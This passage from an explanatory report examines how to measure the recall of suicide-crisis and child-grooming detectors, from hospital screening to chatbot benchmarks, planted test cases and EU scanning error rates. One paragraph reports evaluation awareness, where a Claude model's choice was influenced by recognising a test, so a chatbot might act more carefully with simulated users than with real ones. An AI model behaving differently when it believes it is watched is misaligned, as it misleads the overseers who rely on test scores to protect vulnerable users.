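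Brent and colleagues deliberately recruited many psychiatric patients, who made 149 of the 163 suicide attempts. Flagging every psychiatric patient without using the ASQ would have given a recall of 91% and a specificity of 63%, compared with 95% and 59% for the ASQ. Much of the ASQ's apparent success in the whole sample therefore came from separating psychiatric patients from those with physical complaints, which the hospital could do without it. Among psychiatric patients alone, the ASQ flagged 95% of those who later attempted suicide but also 82% of those who didn't.

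The ASQ seems more useful for patients with physical complaints, whom a hospital would otherwise have little reason to consider at risk. Among these patients, it flagged 13 of the 14 who attempted suicide and 17% of the others. But with only 14 cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 66% to nearly 100%.

The result also depends on whether visits or patients are counted. The 18% in Goklish and colleagues' study is for visits. Of the 55 patients who attempted suicide or died by it, 14 (25%) had screened positive at least once in the preceding 90 days. None of the patients who died by suicide had screened positive in that period.

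### What studies are expected to report

Medical journals often ask researchers to follow STARD, a 30-item checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, last revised in 2015. Researchers should report how they recruited participants, whether they set the threshold in advance, and whether the people applying the reference standard knew the test result. They should also account for everyone who dropped out, describe any treatment given between the test and the reference standard, and include confidence intervals. Reviewers use a companion tool, QUADAS-2, to judge the risk of bias in four areas: the choice of patients, the test, the reference standard, and the flow of patients through the study.

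STARD-AI, published in 2025, adds items for software. Under these items, researchers should state where the data came from, who labelled it, how they separated training data from test data, which version of the model they tested, and how well it worked for different groups of people. Work on QUADAS-AI, a matching version of QUADAS, began in 2021.

These are rules for reporting and review, so a study can satisfy STARD and still have a biased design. Brent and colleagues followed it but lost 30% of their patients. They reported who dropped out and gave results by type of complaint, so readers can work out how much dropout and complaint type might matter.

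STARD also requires a table that compares the test results with the reference standard, and this table can expose mistakes. DeVylder and colleagues write that 150 of 1,012 youths (14.8%) who came to hospital with a suicide-related problem screened negative on the ASQ. Their table shows that 150 screened negative and another 1,012 screened positive, so they divided the misses by the number who screened positive instead of by all 1,162 cases. The correct miss rate is 12.9%. The error is small here, but if the ASQ had missed half of these patients, the same mistake would have given a miss rate of 100%.

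### From hospitals to chatbots

The two-phase design can be applied directly to chatbot detectors, but it requires a much larger sample. In the hospital example, one in 172 patients who screened negative was a miss, and 860 interviews found about five. In the running example, a random sample of 860 unflagged conversations would contain no misses about 84% of the time. The Ash study used the full design on a small scale, but its 600 random conversations contained only six crises.

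A questionnaire would need far fewer people, because suicidal thoughts are much more common than conversations about them. Cotter and colleagues cite a federal survey in which 5.3% of US adults reported suicidal thoughts. If a chatbot's users were similar, about 53 of 1,000 random users would report such thoughts on a questionnaire. If the detector had flagged ten of those 53, its recall by this standard would be 19%, with an interval from roughly 10% to 32%.

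This figure would count suicidal users who never write about being suicidal, so it would be an unfair test of the detector. The users in most distress might not answer, and the operator would need to have help ready for those who did.

Follow-up is harder for a chatbot operator than for a hospital. A hospital knows its patients' names and can check its own records and the state's death records. Many chatbot users give only an email address, and an operator would need their consent to match them with medical records. Those who consented might not be typical of all users, as with volunteers for an audit.

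Unlike a hospital using spoken questions, an operator can run a new detector on old conversations. If the operator already knows what happened to some of those users, the new detector's flags can't have changed those outcomes. The old detector's banners and the chatbot's replies may still have prevented some attempts, especially among users who wrote openly about suicide. A new detector that is good at recognising the same explicit messages would then look worse than it is.

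## Scripted, simulated and planted test cases

All the methods so far require finding real crises before counting how many the detector missed. Developers can skip that search by having people or language models write messages like those of someone in crisis, then counting how many the detector flags.

Writing test cases takes far less time than finding real ones by random sampling. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample needs about a million conversations to include 1,000 crises, and one person reading at the speed of legal reviewers would take about 20 years to get through them. A clinician who wrote ten messages an hour would finish 1,000 in 100 hours. The operator in the running example already has 800 real crises among its flags, but it can't use them to measure recall because the detector caught them all.

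### What a score on written crises means

If a detector flags 950 of 1,000 scripted crises, its recall on that set is 95%. The exact interval runs from about 93% to 96%, but it accounts only for chance in which cases ended up in the set, not for the difference between what writers imagine and what users type. For example, one Ash user set up a private code for talking about suicide, which few writers would have thought of.

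Crises written for a test also tend to be easy to recognise, like the mostly explicit ones in Nelson and colleagues' set, so they can produce a spectrum effect. If the same language model wrote both the training and test messages, the detector may have learned that model's phrasing, which real users don't share.

### Testing the detector or the reply

A written crisis case can test the detector, the chatbot's reply or both, but AI companies mostly publish scores for replies. Moen's *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (2026), a review of published tests that appears on an app company's website, includes one of the few figures for a detector. A consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts, a recall of 29% (confidence interval 8% to 58%).

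A good reply doesn't prove that the chatbot recognised the crisis. A chatbot that gave a helpline number in reply to every sad message would pass many tests without distinguishing suicidal users from sad ones. By contrast, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources. A reply score can therefore be higher or lower than recall, and converting one into the other requires grading both.

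### Weighting by type of crisis

A developer can get closer to recall in real use by testing each type of crisis separately and weighting the results:

$$\text{recall in use} = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Here *r*ₖ is the detector's recall on crises of type *k*, and *w*ₖ is that type's share of real crises. Suppose a detector flags 99% of explicit statements and 50% of indirect ones. If a fifth of real crises are indirect, its recall in use is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 50%, or 89%. If three fifths are indirect, recall is 70%.

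Chatbots' replies also seem to vary with the type of case. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests of six major models by the company Mpathic. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the signs of risk were subtle or built up over a long conversation.

The test set needs plenty of indirect cases, though the mix doesn't have to be realistic because the weights correct for it. If the set has only 50 indirect cases and the detector flags 25, recall on indirect crises could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. If three fifths of real crises are indirect, recall in use could then be anywhere from 61% to 78%, however many explicit messages the developer added.

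The weights are hard to estimate. An operator that bases them on the crises its detector has flagged will underestimate the share that are indirect, because the detector misses more of those. Suppose it flags 396 of 400 explicit crises and 300 of 600 indirect ones. Indirect crises are then 43% of those flagged, but 60% of the total. Using 43% as the weight would give a recall of 78%, when it is really 70%.

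Dividing each count by the recall for its type corrects this. The operator would estimate 396 ÷ 0.99 = 400 explicit crises and 300 ÷ 0.5 = 600 indirect ones, without anyone reading an unflagged conversation. The indirect estimate is right only if real indirect crises are as easy to detect as the written ones. If the detector flags only 30% of the real ones, the same 300 flags would mean 1,000 indirect crises, and overall recall would be about 50%. The calculation also omits any type of crisis that the detector never flags.

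### Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores

In 2025 Anthropic published test scores for its model Claude Opus 4.5. When a single written message about suicide or self-harm showed clear risk, the model responded appropriately 98.6% of the time. In longer conversations it did so in 86% of scenarios, a failure rate ten times as high. Length may not fully explain the difference, because the longer test also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing.

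The third test used real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button. Older Claude models had handled some of these badly, and the new model had to continue them from the middle. Anthropic considers this test harder, but Opus 4.5 scored 91% on it and 86% in the other long conversations. The smaller Sonnet 4.5 scored lower on this test (73%) than in the other long conversations (78%), so the tests evidently don't measure one skill at different levels of difficulty.

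These figures don't measure the recall of the classifier that triggers Claude's crisis banner. Anthropic describes that classifier in the same post but gives no error rates for it. The company also ran the tests without Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives on Claude.ai.

The system prompt can matter a lot. In June 2026 Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by updating the system prompt. Other companies that build apps on these models have to write their own system prompts, so their users may not get the same protection.

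Scores from different years may not be comparable either. According to *Section 8*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 94% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Opus 4.6 scored 64%. The older Opus 4.5 had scored 86%, but the summary mentions updated graders that check for crisis referrals, so Opus 4.6 may have been graded more strictly.

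OpenAI chooses test examples that are likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The October 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version.

Hard cases make it easier to see whether a new version is better, but the size of the improvement may differ for ordinary users. OpenAI also estimated how much less often the new version failed in real traffic.

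| Topic | Failures on the hard test | Reduction on the hard test | Reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The way developers choose examples could explain some of the difference. If they pick conversations in which the old model failed, the test set concentrates on that model's weaknesses. A new model with different weaknesses would look better on it even if it failed just as often in real use. The real-traffic figures presumably leave out the crises that OpenAI's systems overlooked, because OpenAI can grade only the conversations it finds.

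### Simulated users

A fixed message can't test a conversation that develops over many turns, so some developers have a language model play the user. In VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental-health company Spring Health, one model plays a person described in a written profile and talks to the chatbot. A second model then judges the conversation using a rubric that clinicians helped write.

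*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had ten profiles. The current version, described in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), has 100. Clinicians set the proportions at 30% high risk of suicide, 30% medium, 30% low and 10% none. That mix gives good coverage, but a service with a different mix of users would need to reweight the results.

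VERA-MH grades only the chatbot's text, not banners or referrals to human staff. One part of the rubric covers whether the chatbot detected the risk, but Belli and colleagues warn against using that part alone to measure detection accuracy.

Bentley and colleagues had clinicians check an earlier version, and the simulated users were its weak point. Each profile specified how openly the user should disclose suicidal thoughts (low, moderate or high), but the clinicians' ratings matched the profile only 36.5% of the time. Random guessing would match about a third of the time.

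Inaccurate profile labels would ruin a calculation of recall by type. Suppose a developer used the profiles to sort conversations into equal groups of explicit and indirect crises, but the labels were no better than random. A detector that flags 99% of explicit crises and 50% of indirect ones would then appear to flag about 75% of both, and weighting the groups differently wouldn't change the overall estimate. It would be better to sort the conversations by the clinicians' ratings.

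The clinicians gave the realism of the simulated users' problems a median rating of 4 out of 5 and their way of writing a 3, and noticed that the users tended to repeat themselves. The judge model agreed with the clinicians most closely when users were at imminent risk and spoke openly, though these subgroups were small. If that pattern is real, automated grading is least reliable for the veiled crises that detectors are most likely to miss.

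Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of AI models, and had automated judges look for 14 kinds of behaviour. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide.

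Many of the 157 users were difficult edge cases, so these results don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. Transluce also found that, apart from resource banners, the chatbot apps were not generally safer than the versions that developers use. This doesn't fit well with Anthropic's account of its system prompt, although the two companies tested different behaviours.

To make its simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people talk to chatbots about mental health. Axios' *Study*, a news report on the project, explains that the companies scanned users' chats and shared patterns, not the conversations themselves. Using these patterns is probably better than relying on clinicians' imagination, but if the scans missed people who only hinted at their distress, the simulated users will be too open about theirs.

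A chatbot might also behave differently because it recognises a test. If it is more careful with simulated users than with real ones, its score will be too high. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. Those audits weren't about mental health, and cheema criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

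### Why repeated runs are not new cases

Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers often ask it repeatedly. HealthDay (2025) describes a study in which Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 suicide-related questions 100 times. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk, and the researchers recorded whether each chatbot answered directly.

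That produced 3,000 answers per chatbot, but they cover only 30 situations. The study measured very precisely how each chatbot handles those 30 questions and much less precisely how it would handle others. The *design effect* is the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an estimate. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k \times m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

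Here *k* is the number of questions, *m* is the number of times the researchers ask each one, and the denominator is the design effect. The correlation *ρ* is 1 if a question always gets the same kind of answer, and 0 if two answers to one question are no more alike than answers to different questions. The table applies the formula to 30 questions asked 100 times each.

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Design effect | Effective sample size |
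|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 275 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 59 |
| 0.9 | 90.1 | 33 |
| 1 | 100 | 30 |

The correlation was probably high in this study, because ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very low-risk questions directly, and none of the three chatbots ever directly answered a very high-risk one. With a correlation of 0.5, a measured rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points if all 3,000 answers were treated as independent.

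McBain and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the odds of a direct answer between very low-risk questions and those at low, medium or high risk. They concluded that the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the intermediate levels. But the study averaged only six questions per level, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Asking 300 questions ten times each would also produce 3,000 answers, and with a correlation of 0.5 the effective sample size would be 545 instead of 59. Some repetition still helps find questions that a chatbot usually handles well but occasionally gets badly wrong. Repetition adds nothing for a detector that always gives the same text the same score.

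Simulated conversations also cluster, because those with the same profile tend to be alike. Bentley and colleagues produced 90 conversations from ten profiles, nine from each. If conversations with the same profile had a correlation of 0.5, the 90 would be worth about 18 independent ones. Their interval for agreement between clinicians, 0.71 to 0.82, treats all 90 as independent, so it may well be too narrow. Transluce's 50,000 conversations come to about 650 per model variant, or roughly four with each simulated user. Adding profiles would help more than adding conversations in learning how a model handles new kinds of users.

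If a language model writes 1,000 crisis messages by rewording 20 examples, the set may contain little more information than the original 20.

### Planting crises in live traffic

Developers usually run these tests outside the live service. An operator can also plant scripted crisis conversations in its live traffic, as airports insert images of weapons into baggage X-rays. Staff type the conversations into test accounts, and the operator tracks what happens to each one.

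Planted cases test the whole system. Suppose the operator plants 500 crises in a month. The detector flags 400, moderators confirm 320 of those, and the intended help goes out in 300 cases. The detector's recall on these cases is 80%, but the whole system succeeds in only 60%. The operator can also see at which step each of the other 200 cases failed and how long each step took. Testing the detector alone would not reveal a backlog in the review queue or a broken helpline link.

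Planting crises directly in the reviewers' queue is better for testing reviewers on veiled crises, because the detector would otherwise filter out many of them.

The operator can also use planted crises to estimate the total number of real ones, as capture-recapture does with marked fish, but only if the planted crises are as hard to recognise as real ones. If they are easier, and the detector in the running example flags 90% of them, the operator would estimate from its 800 real catches that there were 889 real crises. That would put the number of misses at 89, when there are really 200.

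The planted cases also have to be realistic enough to fool the reviewers. A new account that opens with a suicidal message may look like a test. If reviewers realise that half of the planted cases are tests and mark all of those as crises, but recognise only 60% of the others as crises, they will score 80%. The operator can check by asking reviewers to guess which cases were planted. If they guess better than chance, the score is probably too high.

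Even planted crises that look exactly like real ones can change how reviewers work, because they make crises more common. In the running example, an audit sample of 49,500 unflagged conversations contains about ten misses. Adding 50 planted crises makes crises six times as common, and people tend to miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. That helps the audit, but the reviewers' score on the planted cases would be too optimistic for later audits without them.

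Planting fake emergencies in a live service could delay help for real users. Reviewing 400 flagged planted cases at five minutes each would take about 33 hours. The operator can spread the cases over quiet periods and pause them when the queue is long. It also has to stop each one before anyone alerts the police, a helpline or a relative, so it needs to test those alerts in separate drills with people who have agreed to take part.

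Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, even if they don't know which, because reading about suicide is distressing and secret tests could damage their trust. But a reviewer who suspects a test may also take a real crisis less seriously, so reviewers must treat every case as real until the system identifies it as a test. Real users' messages are the most realistic test material, but operators should have consent before reusing them. Operators also shouldn't put simulated suicidal people into group chats or support forums, where other users might try to help them.

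## Grooming: evidence that arrives late and from a selected set of cases

A single message can show that someone is suicidal, but grooming is a process that may take weeks or months. An adult contacts a child, builds trust and gradually introduces sexual topics, often to obtain images or arrange a meeting. The early messages may be about school or games. Roblox (2025), whose gaming platform is popular with children, notes that friendly chats can take on a different meaning when read as part of a longer history, especially between users of different age groups.

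Reviewers who read single messages would mark much of a grooming conversation as harmless. Reading the whole conversation may not help if the adult's aim isn't clear yet. Certainty may come only when the child tells someone or a court convicts the adult, which can be years later. If the detector flags the conversation only after the adult has abused the child, the flag is correct but too late to protect that child, so it should count as a miss.

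The most useful unit to count is the *relationship*, meaning all the messages between the same two accounts. Counting offenders instead usually gives a higher recall. If a detector has a 40% chance of flagging each grooming relationship, independently of the others, it will flag at least one relationship for 92% of offenders who groom five children each. One flag may be enough to stop an offender, though perhaps not before some of the children have come to harm.

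### Detection delay and recall by a deadline

*Detection delay* is the time, or the number of messages, between the start of a grooming relationship and the first flag. *Recall by a deadline* counts only the flags that come early enough:

$$\text{recall by deadline } d = \frac{\text{grooming relationships flagged by } d}{\text{all grooming relationships}}$$

The deadline can be a number of messages or an event. The table shows an invented example with 100 grooming relationships.

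| Deadline | Flagged by then | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50th message | 30 | 30% |
| Adult's first request for an image or a meeting | 55 | 55% |
| End of the conversation | 80 | 80% |

If a detector flags 80 of 100 grooming relationships, its operator could truthfully report 80% recall even if 25 of those flags came after the adult's first request and only 55 came before it. Relationships that began last week may not have reached that point yet, so the operator should leave them out or compare only relationships of the same age.

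Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, measure delay as the number of messages before the first warning. They turn each delay *l* into a penalty between 0 and 1:

$$\text{penalty}(l) = -1 + \frac{2}{1 + e^{-p(l-1)}}$$

They chose *p* so that a warning after 90 messages has a penalty of 0.5, because the typical chat in their labelled data contained about 20 grooming messages by then. A detector's speed is 1 minus its median penalty, and its final score is its speed multiplied by F1.

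The median delay covers only the grooming chats that the detector flagged, and it can be short even when many warnings come very late. If a detector flagged 51 of 100 grooming chats after ten messages and the other 49 after 2,000, its median delay would be ten messages, but its recall by the 90th message would be 51%.

### Why the known cases are probably easier

An operator usually learns of a grooming relationship because a child or parent reported it, the police investigated it or a detector flagged it. Suppose a service has 1,000 grooming relationships, half of which nobody reports. The unreported ones are harder to detect, perhaps because the adult's intentions are less obvious, which would also make the child less likely to report them.

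| | Relationships | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Never reported | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 650 | 65% |

If the operator tests the detector on reported cases, the miss rate appears to be 10% when it is really 35%. Adding the 200 unreported cases that the detector found makes the error worse, because none of them are misses. The detector then appears to catch 650 out of 700 cases, which is a miss rate of about 7%.

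If an operator knows only that half of all cases go unreported and that recall on reported cases is 90%, overall recall could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. Testing more reported cases would not narrow that range.

Cases that reach the police or a court are an even smaller selection. Danish authorities told the European Commission that they received 10,918 reports of online child sexual abuse of all kinds in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. Convictions also require strong evidence, so cases with explicit messages are probably overrepresented among them.

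### PAN 2012 and its decoys

Most research on grooming detection doesn't use children's conversations, because privacy and the law make them extremely hard to obtain. In Germany, for example, it is illegal for researchers to possess chat logs with sexual content involving children.

Researchers instead rely on chats published by the Perverted Justice Foundation. Until 2019, its trained adult volunteers, called decoys, posed as children in public chat rooms. The foundation published chats with people who were later convicted, so the data include only offenders who approached a decoy and were then convicted.

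PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, used these chats for a 2012 contest to identify sexual predators. The organisers added harmless conversations from other chat sites, including sexual ones between consenting adults, and cut everything into segments of up to about 150 messages. Vogt and colleagues count 222,000 segments, 2.58% of them from grooming chats. Predators were a much smaller share of users. *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile*, by one of the competing teams, counts 142 among the 97,671 users in the training data, or 0.15%.

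According to PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012*, the best team at finding predators scored 0.9346 on F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall. A system with 98% precision and 79% recall would get about the same score, so a winning system could still miss a fifth of the predators. Teams also had to identify the lines most typical of predatory behaviour, which is closer to deciding when a detector should have raised a flag. On a measure that favours recall, the best score for this task was 0.4762, and the team that was best at finding predators scored 0.0002.

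Even the high scores may overstate how well the models detect grooming. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) points out that the organisers didn't remove cues specific to each chat site. Since the grooming chats and the harmless ones came from different sites, a model could score well partly by recognising the site.

*Effectiveness of machine learning methods in detecting grooming* (Leiva-Bianchi, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 33 studies. The most accurate type of model had an accuracy of 92%, and another type had a recall of 74%. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how much of each study's data was grooming. On the PAN 2012 segments, for example, a detector that never flagged anything would be 97.4% accurate.

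### Later work on early detection

Short, unordered segments can't show how early a detector would have flagged a chat, so Vogt and colleagues combined 497 complete decoy chats with PAN's harmless segments. Their best system used the language model BERT to check the last 50 messages each time a new one arrived, and raised a warning once more than half of the last ten checks indicated grooming. Its median delay was 18 messages, in chats with a median length of 1,055. Measured on segments, its recall was 96% and its precision 82%.

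An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, tested the same kind of system on the same number of harmless segments, 11,733, but counted each grooming chat once instead of splitting it into many segments. Precision was only 22%. Both tests produced between 250 and 300 false alarms, but Vogt and colleagues' test had 1,426 grooming segments, while An and colleagues' had 69 grooming chats.

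An and colleagues also considered whether warnings came too early, counting a warning as correct only if it came at a message that annotators had labelled as risky. They trained a new model to wait for such a message, and report a recall of 98.3% and a precision of 47.5%. Their results imply that the model flagged 68 of the 69 grooming chats, 59 at a risky message and nine too early. The calculation treats the nine early warnings as false alarms and leaves those chats out of the recall, so the reported recall is 59 out of 60. Out of all 69 chats, the model flagged 85.5% at a risky message. The difference is larger for the older system, which had a reported recall of 100% but flagged only about 15 of the 69 chats at a risky message.

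An early warning could protect a child, but a moderator may dismiss it because the chat looks ordinary. If the detector then stops monitoring the chat, as it does in these tests, the case is missed despite the early warning.

Chat length makes the results look better than they are. The grooming chats averaged 2,050 messages and the harmless ones 36. A detector that flagged one message in 500 at random would eventually flag 98% of chats with 2,050 messages, but only 7% of those with 36. An and colleagues' model raised false alarms in about 0.5% of the harmless chats, but friends can easily exchange 2,000 messages. If each stretch of 36 messages had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the model would wrongly flag about 24% of chats that long.

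### From decoys to real children

Ringenberg explains in *The DVL in the Details* that decoys and police officers work under restrictions, such as not being allowed to start the contact. Vogt and colleagues cite studies that found less coercion and extortion in decoy chats than in chats with real victims. They also note that their data is from 2012 and contains no emojis. A detector could therefore have high recall on decoy chats but still miss many real cases, especially those involving threats.

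The most direct test would be to train a detector on decoy chats and measure its recall on chats with children. In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) came close, using chats between offenders and real victims, police officers or decoys, but they trained a separate model for each group. The models graded the risk in four-message excerpts as moderate, significant or severe. Overall F1 was about 0.70 for police chats, 0.68 for victims and 0.60 for decoys. The lower score for decoys suggests that the groups differ, but doesn't show how well a model trained on decoy chats would work on victims' chats. And since every excerpt came from a grooming chat, the test couldn't measure how well the models distinguish grooming from harmless conversation.

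Fan, Bassenge and Steinebach (2026), in *Luring as a Proxy*, trained models without grooming chats, using 12 other kinds of text such as advertisements, threats and attempts to persuade people to donate. They tested each model on 500 decoy chats and 500 everyday conversations. Accuracy ranged from 2% to 99% and depended heavily on the rule for combining a model's judgements of different parts of a chat. The model trained on threats was 99% accurate when one suspicious part was enough to flag a chat and 81% accurate when most parts had to be suspicious. The model trained on donation requests was 56% accurate under the first rule and 94% under the second. Without grooming chats to test on, a developer wouldn't know which rule to choose. The grooming chats in this test also came from Perverted Justice, so even 99% accuracy is weak evidence of recall on current conversations with children.

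### Detectors on real platforms

Roblox's detector, Sentinel, adds up weak signals across a user's recent messages and alerts investigators when they form a pattern. It compares those messages with two collections of examples, one harmless and one from messages that moderators removed for endangering children, according to ROOST, which helps develop open-source safety tools. Roblox's older filters could judge only a single line or a few lines of text, the company's safety chief said in comments quoted by TechSpot.

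The second collection is a selected set of known cases. InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* (2025) reports that this collection had only 13,000 samples. If Roblox's earlier filters and user reports never revealed some kind of grooming, Sentinel has no examples of it to compare with, and a recall test on similar examples wouldn't show the gap.

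Roblox says Sentinel helped it submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2025. NCMEC is the US organisation that collects such reports and forwards them to the police. If all 1,200 were real, recall would be 80% with 1,500 cases on the platform and 10% with 12,000.

Microsoft developed its grooming detector, Project Artemis, with Roblox and other partners. The European Commission lists it among tools that rate a conversation on several characteristics and estimate the probability that it is grooming. Moderators can use the estimate to decide which conversations to review. Microsoft has used such a system on Xbox Live and Skype and licensed it for free. Vogt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they knew of no details about the measured performance of any grooming detector in real use.

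### Europe's error rates

The European Commission's 2025 report covers five companies that voluntarily scanned for child sexual abuse in 2023 and 2024. None used the standard reporting form, which they said came too late, and they calculated their error rates in different ways.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flagged items that reviewers rejected ÷ flagged items |
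| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored ÷ items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account actions reversed ÷ appeals (0 out of 0) |
| Microsoft | None | None | Not enough data |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flagged cases on which moderators took no action ÷ flagged cases |

Meta's figure is low partly because it leaves out every mistake that nobody appealed. Google's figure covers only software that recognises copies of known images, a much easier task than detecting grooming. Only Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported detecting grooming, and its figure also covers new abuse images. Yubo's figure fell from 20% to 13%, which could mean that its detector improved, or that Yubo raised the threshold and now misses more cases.

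None of the five figures measures misses. Google told the Commission that it monitors its tools for recall as well as precision, but the law only requires figures on false positives. The Commission's report also gives Yubo's 87% "accuracy" next to the 92% from Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, but Yubo's figure is really precision, so the two aren't comparable.

NCMEC received 7,691 grooming reports about the EU in 2022 and 106,069 in 2024. Better detection or changes in what companies report could explain much of the increase, so the increase is poor evidence of how fast grooming is growing.

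### What the figures justify

The EU's current rules allow voluntary scanning until April 2028, while negotiators try to agree on permanent ones. Breyer's *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026) reports that talks in September ended without a deal. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content. In early December, they had not decided whether permanent rules would allow scanning for grooming at all, or whether scanning should require specific targets and a judge's approval. The next round of talks is due on 8 December.

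The European Commission acknowledges that there is too little data to decide whether scanning is proportionate, meaning that its benefits justify the intrusion on privacy. But it also finds "no indications" that the exemption from privacy law that makes scanning legal "is not proportionate". It argues that scanning has helped protect many children, and that it would be wrong to set a minimum number of children that scanning must rescue.

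In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, calls EU governments' push for a permanent exemption legally and ethically reckless. He argues that lawmakers can't permanently restrict fundamental rights when the Commission admits it can't judge whether the scanning is proportionate or link it to convictions. He also considers the error rates significant.

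Breyer seems right that a lack of evidence against scanning doesn't show that it works. The Commission's count of identified children doesn't show this either, because it includes children whom police found in other ways. Germany alone reported 19,344 children in 2024 and couldn't separate out cases that had nothing to do with the internet. The missing data also doesn't show that scanning is ineffective.

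The dispute over grooming detection rests on very little evidence. Yubo's figures suggest that 13% to 20% of its flags were wrong, which is evidence about the harm to innocent users, but only on one app. The benefit depends on how many grooming relationships the detectors find in time, and no company in the report gave a figure for that.

### Auditing whole relationships

A random audit can find grooming that nobody reported, but reviewers have to read all the messages in each relationship they sample. Suppose the 1,000 grooming relationships in the earlier example are among a million relationships between adults and children, and the detector flags about 10,000 of the million. Reviewers would have to read about 28,000 unflagged relationships to find ten of the 350 misses. At an average of 200 messages each, they would read nearly 5.7 million messages, many of them written by children who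 were not being groomed.

The operator could instead draw messages at random and then read the relationships they belong to. A relationship with 2,000 messages would then be 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 20, so the operator would have to weight each relationship by 1 divided by its number of messages. This approach could be efficient if grooming relationships tend to be long, though a short one would have a very large weight. The operator could also sample more heavily from relationships in which the two users' ages differ most, but Vogt and colleagues warn that users can easily give a false age.

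Reviewers should assess relationships that began at least several months earlier. Otherwise they will mark some grooming as harmless because the adult's intentions aren't clear yet.

### Using later reports

User reports take no extra work to collect and can reveal misses. Suppose an operator receives 200 confirmed reports of grooming. The detector flagged 150 of the reported relationships before the report and another 20 afterwards. Recall by the time of the report is 75%. Counting the later flags would raise it to 85%, even though they protected nobody sooner.

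Successful early flags can make this recall estimate too low, because people are less likely to report a relationship that moderators have already ended. Help after a positive screen has the same effect in hospitals. But reported cases may be easier to detect than unreported ones, which would make the estimate too high. For the same reasons, reports and flags aren't independent, so a capture-recapture estimate based on them could be too high or too low.

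### Replaying confirmed cases

To measure delay, an operator can run its current detector on the stored messages of confirmed cases, one at a time in their original order, and record when it would first have raised a flag. This is probably the best way to compare two versions of a detector, as long as neither was trained on those cases. Police and child-protection organisations could help by telling companies which reports led to confirmed cases. In a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley, Roblox (2026) describes regular feedback from NCMEC, though the changes it mentions are about making reports clearer.

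Yubo told the European Commission that it usually keeps moderation data for 12 months, so if a child first speaks about the abuse two years later, the messages needed to test the detector may be gone. Keeping every child's messages for longer would solve this, but it would considerably reduce their privacy. An operator could instead record only the dates of its flags. It could then still check whether the detector flagged the relationship in time, but not how well a newer version would have done.

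Replaying confirmed cases through the detector gives its recall only for those cases. To estimate overall recall, the operator also needs the share of cases that nobody reports, which an anonymous survey of young users might provide, and the detector's recall on those cases, which requires an audit. In the example, reading 20,000 relationships drawn at random from the million would turn up about ten unreported cases. If the detector had flagged four of the ten, its recall on unreported cases could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Even if the operator knew that exactly half of all cases go unreported and that recall on the reported half is 90%, overall recall could be anywhere from 51% to 82%.

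## What published counts and rates let a reader infer

Replaying old cases and drawing random samples both require access to the conversations. Parents, journalists and regulators rarely have that access, so they must judge a detector by the figures its operator publishes. Most of these figures are counts of the tests the operator ran, the failures it found, or the referrals it made to helplines.

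### A perfect score on 100 messages

October Health's *Risk of Harm Detection* describes a test of the company's chatbot, Luna, on 100 written messages. The messages fell into five groups of 20, including passive suicidal thoughts, explicit plans and ambiguous remarks. Luna passed all 100.

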